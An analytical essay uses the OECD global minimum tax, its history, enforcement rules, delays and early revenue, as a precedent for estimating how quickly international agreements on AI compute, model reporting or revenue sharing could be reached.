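# What the global minimum tax suggests about how fast AI compute agreements could come

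## The tax deal and the AI agreements it is compared with

The global minimum tax is a set of rules under which large multinational companies pay at least 15 percent on their profits in each country where they operate. Governments negotiated it through the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a Paris-based organisation of mostly rich countries, and the first of them began to apply it in 2024. Some researchers and officials now want governments to agree on rules for artificial intelligence, including limits on the computing power used for it. No such agreement exists yet, so any estimate of how long one would take has to draw on agreements on other subjects, such as the minimum tax.

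### Why governments wanted a floor under corporate tax

Countries compete on corporate tax because companies can choose where to invest and, within limits, where to report their profits. A government that cuts its rate may gain a factory or a headquarters, or just some profits on paper. Its neighbours lose what it gains and have a reason to cut their own rates. Economists call this tax competition, and it has gone on for a long time: Goldstein (2026), in *Despite US exemptions, the show goes on*, counts more than forty years of falling rates. According to the OECD's *Corporate Tax Statistics 2026* (2026), the average rate on the statute books fell from 28.0 percent in 2000 to 21.5 percent in 2019. Then the fall stopped. The average was 21.2 percent in 2020 and 21.2 percent again in 2026. (The minimum tax can't be the whole explanation, since the rate levelled off years before anyone collected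 it, though governments that saw it coming may have held back from further cuts.)

Companies respond by shifting profits. The OECD defines profit shifting as tax planning that exploits gaps and mismatches between countries' rules to move profits artificially to places with low taxes and little real activity. Suppose a software group earns 100 million euros a year in a country with a 25 percent rate. Without moving any programmers, it transfers ownership of its code to a subsidiary in a country with a 2 percent rate, then pays that subsidiary 80 million a year in royalties. The royalties count as a cost, so the group owes 5 million at home, on the remaining 20 million of profit, and 1.6 million abroad. Its annual tax bill drops from 25 million to 6.6 million. An older OECD estimate put the worldwide loss to governments at 100 to 240 billion dollars a year, or 4 to 10 percent of all corporate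 tax revenue. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) point out in *Position* that AI companies are well placed to do the same thing, because their most valuable assets are also intangible and easy to assign to a foreign affiliate.

A country that acts alone against profit shifting runs some risk of driving companies away. In 2015 more than 60 countries completed a first package of measures against it, and in 2016 the OECD and the G20 group of large economies created the Inclusive Framework to open the work to others. The later negotiations took place in this body, which now has about 147 member countries and jurisdictions, including tax havens as well as the countries that lose money to them. In October 2021 most members endorsed the OECD's *Statement on a Two-Pillar Solution to Address the Tax Challenges* (2021), which set out two plans with different aims.

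Pillar One dealt with which countries may tax a company's profits. Under the traditional rules, a country can tax a foreign company's profits only if the company has a substantial presence there, and an online business can have millions of customers in a country with hardly any presence. Pillar One would have given those customers' countries a share. It covered groups with more than 20 billion euros of turnover and a profit margin above 10 percent, and it reallocated a quarter of the profit above that margin. A group with 100 billion euros in revenue and 30 billion in profit would have 20 billion above the margin, and countries would divide the right to tax 5 billion of it according to where the sales were. In exchange, governments would drop their digital services taxes, which are levies on the revenue of online companies. The deal needed a new multilateral treaty, and none is in force.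 The talks had stalled by April 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Countries More Interested in Digital Tax Talks, OECD Official Says* (2026), although the official in the headline saw growing interest in more discussion.

Pillar Two is the minimum tax itself, and it covers how much tax a company pays in total. It applies to groups with at least 750 million euros of revenue. If such a group pays less than 15 percent in some country, a top-up tax makes up the difference. The software group above pays 2 percent on 80 million euros in its low-tax subsidiary, so it would owe another 13 percent, or 10.4 million euros (ignoring a deduction that the rules allow for staff and equipment). The low-tax country can collect that money first. If it does not, the country where the group has its headquarters can, and if that country does not either, other countries where the group operates can.

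The order of claims changes the incentives of a tax haven. A very low rate used to attract profits. Once enough other countries apply the rules, a haven that keeps its low rate and collects no top-up leaves that tax for another country to collect. Several low-tax jurisdictions have responded by taxing the profits themselves. Ireland expects 5 billion euros from the tax in 2027 and 3 billion a year over the longer term, according to The Irish Times' *OECD ‘top-up’ corporate tax to deliver €5bn boost to exchequer next year* (2026). Guernsey, Jersey and Bermuda also anticipate windfalls, according to Speck's *Do Tax Havens Win Under Pillar 2?* (2026). Speck asks whether these places will spend the windfall on new incentives for the same companies, which would restart the competition in another form.

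### What compute is, and why it looks governable

Compute means both the chips and data centres used to train and run AI models and the amount of calculation this hardware performs. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists compute, data and algorithms as the three technical inputs to AI. Data, algorithms and trained models are information, so anyone who has a copy can make another for almost nothing and send it abroad within hours, but a chip is a physical object that only one party can have at a time.

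Sastry and colleagues build their case for governing AI through compute on this difference. Training an advanced model often takes thousands of specialised chips in a large building that uses a lot of power, so it is hard to hide. Sellers can refuse to deliver chips, inspectors can count them and work out their computing capacity, and very few companies can make them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the Dutch company ASML is currently the only maker of the lithography machines that the most advanced chips require, the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, and three firms produce the high-bandwidth memory used with them. A coalition could therefore start tracking new AI chips at a handful of factories.

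Chips that have already left the factory are a harder problem. Koopmanschap and Barten cite work by the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner but matched only 15 percent of them to specific facilities. Epoch AI looked only for large sites and relied on public sources, so a government with inspectors and spies would do better. Better algorithms also reduce the compute needed for a given capability, and smaller facilities are easier to hide. Compute therefore seems easier to govern than software, but not necessarily easy.

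Most proposals cover only frontier models, which are AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. Capability is difficult to define in a statute, so lawmakers often use a compute threshold, an amount of calculation or hardware above which a rule applies. California's law on frontier AI sets the threshold at 10²⁶ operations and counts later rounds of training as well as the first, according to JD Supra's *California SB 53*. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second would need about 3,200 years to do that many, and ten thousand such chips would need just under four months. A threshold can also be based on the speed of a cluster of chips, in operations per second. This is easier for inspectors to use, because a cluster's speed is known before anyone trains a model on it.

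### Three kinds of AI agreement and their tax counterparts

Little published work compares the minimum tax with AI agreements. The comparisons below are therefore inferences from how each agreement works, and neither tax scholars nor AI researchers have established them.

In a compute agreement, governments commit to limit the chips and data centres available for AI, or to monitor what their owners do with them. Koopmanschap and Barten divide such an agreement into rules, an institution that enforces the rules and settles disputes, and technical means of checking compliance, such as chip tracking and on-site inspection. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), for example, proposes a treaty with a compute threshold above which developers would face rigorous oversight, including audits of their models and security. The tax counterpart is Pillar Two. In both cases, each government is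 tempted to offer companies easier terms than its neighbours do, and the agreement responds by setting a common minimum that applies only to the largest companies. A country that stays out of either agreement can hope to attract the business that stricter countries push away. The two differ most on money, because a government that adopts Pillar Two gets revenue for it, whereas one that restricts its own data centres gives up something it wants.

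In a model-reporting agreement, governments would require developers to report on their frontier models and would share the reports with one another. The reports might cover how developers trained and tested the models, and what has gone wrong since release. California, New York and the European Union already have frameworks that cover the reporting of serious incidents. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compares their deadlines, which are 72 hours in New York's law and vary with severity in California's law and the EU's code of practice. But governments have no standing arrangement for sharing the reports they receive.

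Tax authorities have a system for sharing company information. Large multinationals file a country-by-country report of their profits, taxes and activities with one tax authority, which sends it to its counterparts abroad. The OECD's latest statistics draw on such reports from almost 9,400 groups. The minimum tax adds a separate return, and governments planned to first exchange these returns in December 2026, according to IBFD's *OECD Issues Tax Report to G20 Finance Ministers, Central Bank Governors*. This kind of exchange is the counterpart of AI model reporting. In both cases, a company gives one government sensitive information, and the arrangement works only if that government trusts the others to keep it confidential.

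*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Clare, Manning and Dennis) distinguishes three things that leading AI countries and companies could share with everyone else: the resources for building AI, access to finished systems, and the financial proceeds. From here on, "revenue-sharing agreement" means one that covers only the proceeds. Proposals include the global fund for AI that the UN Secretary-General has called for and a "Windfall Trust" that would direct a percentage of the returns from advanced AI to people everywhere, both mentioned in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (2026).

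Pillar One is the natural match. Its premise was that the country where a company has its headquarters should not be the only one to tax profits earned from customers elsewhere. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2025) reasons similarly about AI, on the grounds that workers, users, data and infrastructure in many countries contribute to an AI company's profits. One remedy it lists is to divide profits by formula, which is roughly what Pillar One set out to do. A global fund is a looser fit because Pillar One gave money to countries in proportion to sales, so a poor country with few paying customers would have received little.

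### What one case can support

Researchers have more often looked for precedents outside tax. *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) describes attempts to draw lessons for military AI from the control of nuclear weapons, and the World Economic Forum's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (2026) draws on tradable emission permits. The tax deal has some advantages over these as a precedent. It is recent, so governments made it under political conditions similar to today's. It constrains rich, mobile companies with good lawyers, and many of them are American technology companies, as are the leading AI developers. It also works through national laws. The 2021 statement gives Pillar Two the status of a "common approach", which means that no member has to adopt the rules but every member accepts that others may apply them. Even so, in *The Latest on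 the Global Tax Agreement*, Bunn and Bray count 65 countries that had drafted or passed legislation by August 2025. AI rules may well have to spread the same way if governments can't agree on a treaty.

The minimum tax deal's most important member turned against it, which is the event that people who plan AI agreements have most reason to fear. The United States helped broker the deal in 2021, then rejected it in January 2025 and threatened retaliation. A year later, the other members agreed to exempt American groups from most of the tax. Whether the deal survived depends on what one wanted from it. Goldstein thinks it did, since the framework is still in place and governments can repair it later. *US’ Global Minimum Tax Carveout Is an Illusion of Sovereignty*, a commentary in Bloomberg Government, says it is more likely that other countries will now seek their own exits and the system will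 unravel. Governments are still collecting the tax for now, which is more than most people would expect after the largest economy in the agreement walked away.

Still, the tax deal is only one case, so it is a rough guide to how long agreements take and not a forecast by itself. It is also a case that succeeded, while an earlier attempt failed. In 1992, a panel of experts proposed a 30 percent minimum corporate tax for the European Community, and the member states did not adopt it. Using that attempt as the precedent would give a very different idea of how fast governments can agree. The tax negotiation also depended mainly on Washington, whereas a compute agreement would need Beijing just as much.

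The same governments launched both pillars in the same statement, but Pillar Two went ahead through national laws while Pillar One got stuck as a treaty. The legal form may have made the difference, but Pillar One would also have cost the United States money. Bunn and Bray cite an estimate by the tax staff of the US Congress of 1.4 billion dollars in a single year, with American companies supplying about 70 percent of the profits to be reallocated. Either the treaty or the cost could have been enough to stop Pillar One, and two pillars are too few to separate their effects.

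## How long the minimum tax took, stage by stage

How long an agreement took depends on which two moments in its history one measures between. Five moments stand out for the minimum tax. Governments gave officials a mandate to negotiate it, and later reached political agreement on the main terms. Officials then wrote detailed rules for parliaments to copy into national law. The first laws came into force, and companies began to owe tax under them. Some time after that, companies had to file their first returns.

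The political agreement of October 2021 was only an announcement, and no company owed extra tax when governments made it. The first laws took effect more than two years later. Even then, tax authorities had little to check, because a group gets 18 months from the end of its first fiscal year to file, according to ATO's *Global and domestic minimum tax returns* (2026), a page from the Australian Taxation Office. For a group with calendar-year accounts, the new rules covered profits from January 2024, but the first detailed return wasn't due until 30 June 2026. The tax was therefore law for two and a half years before it was fully in operation.

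### The first attempt, 1996 to 2002

Rich countries had tried to restrain tax competition before. In May 1996 ministers asked the OECD to develop measures against its harmful effects and report back by 1998, according to the foreword to the OECD's *Harmful Tax Competition* (1998). The report came out on 19 May 1998 and set no minimum rate. It targeted tax havens and special low-tax regimes. A country counted as a haven only if it combined little or no tax with secrecy, a failure to share information, or shell companies that did no real business there, so a country that avoided all three could keep a zero rate.

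Sullivan (2007), in *Lessons From the Last War on Tax Havens*, describes what followed. OECD officials examined 47 jurisdictions and in June 2000 published a blacklist of 35. Those that did not promise reform by 31 July 2001 faced possible sanctions, such as withholding taxes on payments to their residents. The havens organised against the list, and lobbyists in Washington pressed the new Bush administration. On 10 May 2001 the Treasury secretary, Paul O'Neill, withdrew American support for the campaign against tax competition. Two months later, in *Statement of Paul H. O'Neill Before the Senate Committee On Governmental Affairs*, he argued that the project should focus on helping countries get information about suspected tax evaders. By then the OECD had postponed the deadline to November and dropped the test for shell companies.

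Sullivan doubts that those two changes did much damage and puts more weight on the "Isle of Man clause". It let a haven promise to exchange information but do nothing until all the other havens, including the OECD members Luxembourg and Switzerland, had made the same promise. By 2007 there were about 15 bilateral information-exchange agreements, out of the 990 that Sullivan calculated the project ideally needed.

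Information exchange eventually spread with G20 backing after 2008. According to the OECD's report to G20 leaders (2020), close to 100 jurisdictions automatically exchanged data on financial accounts in 2019, more than twenty years after the first mandate. These exchanges still did not set a minimum tax rate.

### From profit shifting to a minimum tax, 2013 to 2019

The OECD gave G20 finance ministers its *Action Plan on Base Erosion and Profit Shifting* in July 2013. In it, the OECD described the worries of 1998 as no less relevant 15 years later, but thought that countries now competed less through special regimes for foreigners and more through lower rates for whole types of income, such as income from intangible assets. The plan had 15 actions, none of them a minimum tax, and the OECD expected to finish most of them within two years.

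That makes July 2013 a doubtful starting date, although later negotiators used much of what the plan produced. One of its actions created the country-by-country reports, from which the minimum tax took its size threshold. The Inclusive Framework on base erosion and profit shifting (BEPS) also grew out of this work. It first met in Kyoto on 30 June 2016, with 82 countries taking part, according to EY's *BEPS associates increased to 82 countries* (2016). The OECD's *Inclusive Framework on BEPS* gives a count of 100 a year later. When talks on a minimum tax began, governments already had a place to hold them and a definition of a large company.

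The minimum tax grew out of an argument about how to tax digital business, which made no progress for several years. In the 2015 package, the OECD discussed several options and recommended none. The G20 finance ministers asked for an interim report in March 2017 and received it a year later, but the members of the Inclusive Framework could not agree on what conclusions to draw from it. In January 2019, the members grouped the competing proposals into two pillars, on the understanding that studying a proposal did not commit anyone to it.

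On 28 and 29 May 2019 the members, by then 129, approved the OECD's *Programme of Work to Develop a Consensus Solution to the Tax Challenges* (2019). It instructed officials to develop a right to "tax back" profits that other countries had taxed too lightly. The members wanted an outline by January 2020 and a final report by the end of 2020, a schedule they called extremely ambitious. May 2019 is the best date for the mandate because that is when governments first asked for detailed work on a minimum tax and set a deadline for it.

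### Why governments agreed in 2021

The members missed the deadline. On 9 October 2020 they finished blueprints, technical designs for each pillar that left some political questions open, and moved the target for agreement to mid-2021. In the OECD press release *International community renews commitment to address tax challenges from digitalisation*, they blamed the pandemic and political differences.

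The pandemic probably slowed the agreement in some ways and hastened it in others. It disrupted the talks, though officials still held almost 70 days of mostly virtual meetings from February 2020. It also left governments short of money and, as the OECD told G20 leaders, made the public less tolerant of profitable companies that paid little tax. The OECD expected the minimum tax to raise up to 100 billion dollars a year, which must have looked more attractive to finance ministers in 2021 than in 2019.

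Governments also feared a trade war. Some had introduced their own digital services taxes without waiting for an agreement, and these fell heavily on American companies. The OECD estimated in 2020 that a worldwide spread of these taxes, and of retaliation against them, could in the worst case cut global output by more than 1 percent a year. On 2 June 2021 USTR, the American government's trade office, announced tariffs on goods from Austria, India, Italy, Spain, Turkey and the United Kingdom over their digital taxes. It immediately suspended the tariffs for up to 180 days, which gave negotiators until late November to finish the talks. Digital taxes fell under Pillar One, but the members had decided in 2019 to work on both pillars in parallel, so the tariff threat probably also sped up work on Pillar Two, the minimum tax.

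On 20 May 2021, four months after Joe Biden took office, the U.S. Treasury (2021) proposed a global minimum tax of at least 15 percent. The administration wanted 21 percent on the foreign earnings of American companies, which some countries considered excessive, and the talks had been about 12.5 percent before the United States re-engaged (Fortune, 2021). The 15 percent proposal was much closer to what other governments could accept. By 9 July, 132 members had agreed to the statement in the OECD's *Addressing the tax challenges arising from the digitalisation of the economy* (2021). On 8 October, 136 of 140 agreed to the final terms, with Kenya, Nigeria, Pakistan and Sri Lanka the exceptions (KPMG, 2021).

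The change of American administration seems to explain the timing best. Digital taxes, tariff threats and pandemic debts all existed in late 2020, when the talks were missing their deadline. Then in 2021 a new American administration wanted the tax, and countries agreed less than five months after it made its proposal. (The earlier project had lost American support in May 2001.) But the new administration inherited finished blueprints, which it would have had to wait for if it had taken office in 2019.

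### From the agreement to the first returns

Officials promised model rules by the end of November 2021 and published them on 20 December, ten weeks after the political agreement. The work took longer than ten weeks in total, because committees had already settled much of the design for the blueprints. The model rules were also quicker to produce because they are a template for national laws, which no government had to sign or ratify. Countries that chose to adopt the rules were supposed to follow the template (EY, 2021).

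Treaties tend to take longer. In the 2013 plan, the OECD warned that amending thousands of bilateral tax treaties one by one could be very slow, and it proposed a single convention to amend many of them together. Governments began signing that convention in June 2017. By the end of September 2020, 94 jurisdictions had signed it but only 53 had ratified it, according to the OECD. The Pillar One treaty, which governments hoped to sign by mid-2022, has made less progress and is still not in force.

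Parliaments still had to pass the model rules into law, which took longer than governments had planned. In the OECD's October 2021 statement, governments said they intended to pass laws in 2022 and apply them in 2023. The backstop rule, which gives other countries the last claim on the top-up tax, was to follow in 2024. The OECD's December press release, available as EACCNY's *OECD releases Pillar Two model rules for domestic implementation* (2021), still gave 2023 as the starting year.

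The European Union then lost most of 2022 because an EU tax directive needs the consent of every member state, and individual governments held this one up until December. The directive required most member states to start with fiscal years beginning on or after 31 December 2023, and to add the backstop rule a year later. FPS Finance's *Pillar 2* (2026), a notice from the Belgian finance ministry, gives the same starting date. That date technically meets the 2023 target, but nearly all the profits in question belong to 2024.

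Some countries were later still. Portugal's law covers the 2024 tax year but is numbered 41/2024, so Portugal passed it after that year had begun. A group there could have earned profits for months before knowing exactly how Portugal would tax them.

The delays were long compared with the planned timelines. In May 2019 the members gave themselves 19 months to reach agreement, and they took 29. In October 2021 they planned for the tax to take effect in 2023, which was about 15 months away if they meant January, but it took 27. Only the model rules came close to their deadline, and they were the only step that officials could complete without new concessions from ministers or votes in parliament.

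Filing took another two and a half years, partly by design. Companies had to collect figures for every country in which they operate, and tax authorities had to build systems to receive them. Even so, several governments were not ready for the first deadline of 30 June 2026:

- Australia gave every group an automatic extra 30 days, according to ATO's *Reminder* (2026).
- Portugal moved both the information return and payment of the top-up tax to 30 September, as RegFollower (2026) reported.
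- Belgium moved its top-up tax returns to 30 September but kept the June deadline for the information return, according to Deloitte's *Pillar Two* (2026).

On 18 May, six weeks before the deadline, the OECD released a common understanding that allowed countries to waive penalties in some circumstances. RegFollower reports that it also covered cases in which a country would not require its own copy of the return. A group can normally file once, in one country, if that country has an agreement to pass the return to the others. The relief suggests that some of those agreements were not ready. The first filings still came in June, and Tax Journal's *International review for June* (2026) described them as the end of years of preparation.

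By then the members had already changed the deal. On 5 January 2026 they adopted the side-by-side arrangement so that the tax could coexist with the American system (Government of Ireland, *OECD Side-by-Side Agreement Statement*, 2026). The arrangement applies to fiscal years from 1 January 2026, and only the United States qualified when the OECD announced it (RSM, 2026). Governments made this change, the largest to the tax, 51 months after agreeing on it and almost six months before the first returns were due, so they had no full year of returns from which to learn how the original version worked.

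### Two years or more than ten

The table gives the number of months from each possible starting date to three possible end dates, with part months rounded up.

| Starting point | Political agreement (October 2021) | First laws in force (January 2024) | First returns due (June 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate on harmful tax competition (May 1996) | 305 | 332 | 362 |
| Plan against profit shifting (July 2013) | 99 | 126 | 156 |
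| Programme of work (May 2019) | 29 | 56 | 86 |
| American proposal of 15 percent (May 2021) | 5 | 32 | 62 |
| Political agreement (October 2021) | – | 27 | 57 |
| Model rules (December 2021) | – | 25 | 55 |
| First laws in force (January 2024) | – | – | 30 |

The minimum tax took a little over two years to get from the 2019 mandate to the 2021 agreement. Measured from the 2013 plan, it took more than ten years to reach the first laws and about thirteen for companies to file returns.

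The negotiation took 29 months, but it produced only an announcement. Getting from a mandate to a binding rule took 56 months, or a little over four and a half years, and that was with a good start. In 2019 the negotiators already had the Inclusive Framework, a reporting system with a size threshold they could borrow, and staff who had worked on profit shifting for years. Governments might have to create such things first for AI compute, which would put them closer to where tax officials were in 2013. The 126 months from that date are probably too high an estimate, though, because officials spent much of the time on problems other than a minimum tax.

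The five months from the American proposal to the agreement are the least useful figure for planning a new negotiation, because they show only how quickly governments could settle once the designs existed and the largest economy wanted a deal. The figures counted from 1996 overstate the time needed, because they include about a decade, after the first project faded and before the 2013 plan, when the OECD made no comparable attempt to limit tax competition.

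## How the tax is enforced without a treaty

No government has to adopt the minimum tax, as the OECD confirms in its *Central record of legislation with transitional qualified status*, and no international body can fine a country for leaving it out. But if a country stays out, other governments may tax the profits it taxes lightly. Supporters of the tax think this risk is enough to make joining in a country's self-interest. Critics think it works on only some countries, and perhaps only for a while.

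### Who collects the missing 10 million

Suppose a group has a subsidiary that earns 100 million euros in a country with a 5 percent tax rate. The subsidiary pays 5 million there, which is 10 million less than the 15 percent minimum (leaving aside the exclusion for payroll and assets). The group is headquartered in a second country and also operates in France and Italy.

The low-tax country has the first claim. If it has a domestic top-up tax (QDMTT in official documents), it collects the 10 million from the subsidiary, and no other country can collect any of it. It does not have to raise its general tax rate, because the top-up can apply only to groups above the 750 million euro threshold. Cui (2024) points out in *Strategic Incentives for Adopting the Global Minimum Tax* that this tax is optional and first appeared in the model rules of December 2021, two months after the political agreement.

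If the low-tax country has no such tax, the headquarters country can collect the 10 million from the parent company under the parent-country rule (IIR). Many governments already taxed some of their companies' foreign profits and gave credit for tax paid abroad. The parent-country rule similarly taxes the subsidiary's profit at 15 percent and gives credit for the 5 percent already paid. If the headquarters country doesn't apply the rule but the group owns the subsidiary through a holding company in another country, that country can apply it instead.

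If none of these countries acts, the backstop rule (UTPR) lets France and Italy collect the top-up tax. The model rules divide the money between them, half by number of employees and half by the value of tangible assets. Suppose the group has 3,000 employees and 600 million euros of tangible assets in France, and 1,000 employees and 400 million euros of tangible assets in Italy. France has 75 percent of the employees and 60 percent of the assets, so it collects 67.5 percent of the tax, or 6.75 million euros. Italy collects the other 3.25 million. If only France applied the rule, it would collect all 10 million.

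France collects the tax from the group's French company because it cannot bill the subsidiary in the low-tax country. It can do this, for example, by refusing to let the French company deduct some of its costs. At a tax rate of 25 percent, France would have to refuse 27 million euros of deductions to raise 6.75 million. The backstop rule also covers low-taxed profits in the headquarters country itself, which the parent-country rule does not. An American company with generous tax breaks at home could therefore owe tax in France on profits it earned in America.

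### The argument that joining pays

Once other countries apply these rules, the group pays 15 million euros on the subsidiary's profit no matter which government collects it, so the low-tax country gains nothing by choosing not to collect the extra 10 million itself.

Many officials and scholars have made this argument, and Cui collects examples. Mathias Cormann, the OECD's secretary-general, said in 2022 that once enough countries had joined, those that stayed out would be leaving money for others. Lily Batchelder, then a US Treasury official, said the enforcement rules would hold countries to their promises and give outsiders strong reasons to join. The economist Michael Devereux judged the agreement to be in each country's own interest. The law professors David Kamin and Rebecca Kysar went further in 2023, suggesting that similar mechanisms could support cooperation on other subjects,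 such as climate policy.

The argument depends on another government being ready to collect the tax. If nobody applies the parent-country rule or the backstop rule, a low-tax country that introduces a top-up tax only makes itself more expensive for companies. So headquarters countries have to act first, or at least look as though they will. Cui, a law professor at the University of British Columbia, thinks they have little reason to do so.

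### Cui's rebuttal

Cui assumes that governments try to maximise national income, which includes tax revenue and the profits of their own companies. If a government taxes its own company, national income stays the same, because the money only moves from the company to the treasury. If a foreign government taxes that company instead, the money leaves the country. The table applies this reasoning to the example, in millions of euros.

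| Who collects the 10 million | Group keeps | Headquarters government collects | Total for the headquarters country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 95 | 0 | 95 |
| Headquarters country | 85 | 10 | 95 |
| Low-tax country | 85 | 0 | 85 |
| France and Italy | 85 | 0 | 85 |

The headquarters country is as well off collecting the tax as it would be if nobody did. But it can't expect to keep collecting it, because its parent-country rule gives the low-tax country a reason to introduce a domestic top-up tax, which has first claim on the money. The headquarters country then gets nothing, and its company is 10 million poorer. Cui says that Switzerland, Singapore and Hong Kong all made clear they were introducing top-up taxes only because their companies would otherwise pay the money elsewhere.

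Cui cites estimates by Clemens Fuest and Florian Neumeier, based on reports that multinationals file in Germany. If low-tax countries did nothing, Germany's parent-country rule would raise 5.1 to 6.7 billion euros a year from profits that German companies already hold abroad. If those countries introduced their own top-up taxes, they would collect that money, and Germany would raise only 1.7 to 1.9 billion, from profits that its companies no longer shifted abroad. Cui regards this as a very expensive way for Germany to raise revenue.

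The arrangement could break down, because a headquarters country that collects nothing under its parent-country rule loses no revenue by repealing it. After a repeal, its companies could look for places without a top-up tax, and low-tax countries would have a reason to drop theirs.

The backstop rule is supposed to prevent this, but Cui doubts that it can. Suppose France and Italy threaten to collect the 10 million unless the headquarters country adopts the parent-country rule. If it does, the low-tax country introduces a domestic top-up tax and collects the 10 million itself, so the headquarters country ends up with 85 million whether or not it adopts the rule.

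Cui also doubts that the backstop puts much pressure on low-tax countries, because some tax breaks attract investment that would not otherwise come. A company might invest only where it can earn at least 10 percent. A factory costing 100 million euros would earn 9 million a year in the low-tax country, and a tax break worth 1 million raises that to 10 million. If France then uses the backstop to take 1 million from the company's French business, the factory is no longer worth building. Withdrawing the tax break and collecting the money itself would not change that, so the low-tax country gains nothing by joining. It would gain if the factory were worth building without the tax break, but then it should not have offered one.

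France also cannot take more from the group than the group earns in France. If the French business makes 6 million euros a year and France claims 6.75 million, the group would save money by leaving. Cui finds that the backstop does work in one case, when the headquarters country lightly taxes profits earned at home. That country has a good reason to tax those profits itself before foreign governments do, because the money then stays in the country.

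Governments would find it more attractive to adopt a backstop that taxed foreign profits directly, even if another country had already taxed them. But every country where a group operates could then claim the same power over its profits everywhere else, and Cui expects this would lead to conflicts that governments would struggle to settle. The actual backstop yields to domestic top-up taxes, and Cui concludes that it would put little more pressure on other countries even if it were read as a tax on foreign profits.

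### What defenders say about national income

Most of the defenders' arguments predate Cui's paper, but several conflict with its first assumption. The economist Kimberly Clausing argued that low-tax countries were always free to tax these profits, so headquarters countries have no special claim to them. Cui replies that tax competition had kept low-tax countries from doing so until the agreement changed their behaviour. Clausing also thought that a minimum tax rate would let high-tax countries raise their rates. Cui answers that this benefit would have to be worth tens of billions of euros a year to offset the losses, and that no study has found one so large. Companies would also still have some reason to shift profits, since most headquarters countries tax them at well over 15 percent.

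Cui probably overstates the loss by counting all of a group's profit as income of the headquarters country, even though foreigners often own many of the shares. If foreigners owned half the shares in the example, the headquarters country would lose 5 million euros when the low-tax country collected the tax, not 10 million. Governments may also care less about company profits than Cui assumes, especially when voters think that large companies pay too little tax.

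Kamin has defended the minimum tax on political grounds, arguing that it was designed to overcome governments' failure to coordinate and that there are no good alternatives. Vella (2025), in *The Global Minimum Tax and The Future of International Taxation*, argues that governments could instead have taxed companies where their customers are, which is much harder for a company to change than the location of its assets. The minimum tax leaves the old system in place, along with each country's incentive to undercut the others. Cui, who starts from the incentives of headquarters countries rather than the design of the corporate tax, shares Vella's expectation that the arrangement will stay under strain.

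### Which countries adopted which rules

So far, adoption fits the supporters' prediction better than Cui's. In March 2025 the OECD's records listed 29 parent-country rules and 30 domestic top-up taxes, according to RegFollower. By May 2026 the numbers were 44 and 50, according to the OECD's *Global minimum tax release of a common understanding of implementing jurisdictions* (2026). These counts are lower than Bunn and Bray's tally of 65 countries because the OECD leaves out draft laws and laws that have not been through its review.

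The Bahamas, Kenya, Kuwait and Oman were the latest to have domestic top-up taxes approved. Kenya had refused to endorse the political agreement in 2021, but it still adopted the part of the design that raises revenue.

Cui thinks that a self-interested headquarters country should not adopt a parent-country rule, yet 44 countries have one. Many of them are EU members, which had to adopt the rule under the EU directive, and others host so few multinationals that the rule does them almost no harm. Its adoption by Germany, France, Japan, Canada and the United Kingdom is harder to explain. Cui suggests that their governments may have acted for a common goal or made a mistake.

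In early 2024 Cui expected neither the United States nor China to join soon, and named India and Australia among the large economies holding back. Australia has since joined, but the United States has rejected the deal. The tax staff of the US Congress had estimated in 2023 that joining could cost the country tens of billions of dollars in revenue, the kind of loss Cui describes.

Cui argues that early adoption proves little, because low-tax countries can introduce a top-up tax to see whether headquarters countries are serious and repeal it later. At the start of 2024, five jurisdictions, including Switzerland and Barbados, planned to adopt a domestic top-up tax but neither of the other rules. Cui also predicted that low-tax countries would do best to tax only groups that would otherwise pay the tax to another country. Barbados seems to have done something like this, with a tax that OECDPillars,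 a website that tracks the rules, calls a "Conditional QDMTT". In July 2026 Barbados issued guidance for groups that have some Barbados companies covered by another country's parent-country rule and others that face no foreign top-up tax.

### Receipts in Ireland and the low-tax islands

Ireland's top-up adds only a few percentage points to its ordinary corporate tax rate of 12.5 percent, but it applies to very large profits. Multinationals paid an additional 1 billion euros in July 2026 as the 15 percent rate took effect, according to The Irish Times' *Multinationals paid additional €1bn in July* (2026). In November Ireland collected 10.8 billion euros in total corporate tax. The top-up and unexpectedly strong earnings at technology companies both contributed to that figure, according to The Irish Times' *Corporate tax surges to €10.8bn as new top-up rate feeds through* (2026).

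Guernsey now expects about 250 million pounds from the first three years of the tax (88 million for 2025, 84 million for 2026 and 79 million for 2027), more than double its earlier estimate of 120 million, according to Guernsey Press' *Company tax receipts expected to far exceed early estimates* (2026). Guernsey's treasury lead, Charles Parkinson, expects receipts to stay high for perhaps two or three years and then decline as businesses adapt. His committee has used the extra money to postpone a new sales tax by a year, to 2029, and has warned against relying on it for permanent spending.

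Bermuda's corporate tax revenue has risen sharply because international businesses there have been very profitable, but *Expect leaner CIT revenues ahead, Abic chairman warns* (Fox, 2026) reports that an industry leader expects less in future. There are also some signs that companies are leaving. *Exempt company numbers drop as tax kicks in* (Kent, 2026) reports that the number of exempted companies, which are mostly foreign-owned businesses that operate abroad, fell below 10,000 in late 2025 for the first time in at least six years. The tax may not be the only reason for the drop.

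These receipts support part of Cui's argument, because the money is going to host countries rather than to the countries where the groups are headquartered. But they also suggest Cui underestimates how much low-tax countries can gain. Speck relates that Parkinson told the Financial Times fewer than 10 percent of multinationals were leaving Guernsey over the increase. If that is right, most of them had reasons besides a very low rate to be there, and Guernsey could have taxed them earlier without losing them. But many may not have decided yet. Vella told the same newspaper that companies would want to see how the rules settle before they act.

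High receipts in tax havens do not show that the tax has reduced profit shifting. Andrew Leahey, a law professor whom Speck quotes, says policymakers should look at whether multinationals pay more tax overall and have less reason to move profits. It is too early to tell, since the OECD's first analysis of company responses (2026) uses financial statements for 2024, the first year of the tax.

### How governments check one another's laws

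The order of claims works only if governments agree on which national laws count. Suppose the low-tax country in the example passed a top-up tax with loopholes, and it raised 4 million euros instead of 10 million. If other governments accepted it as genuine, the group would avoid 6 million in tax. If only some accepted it, the group could face overlapping claims.

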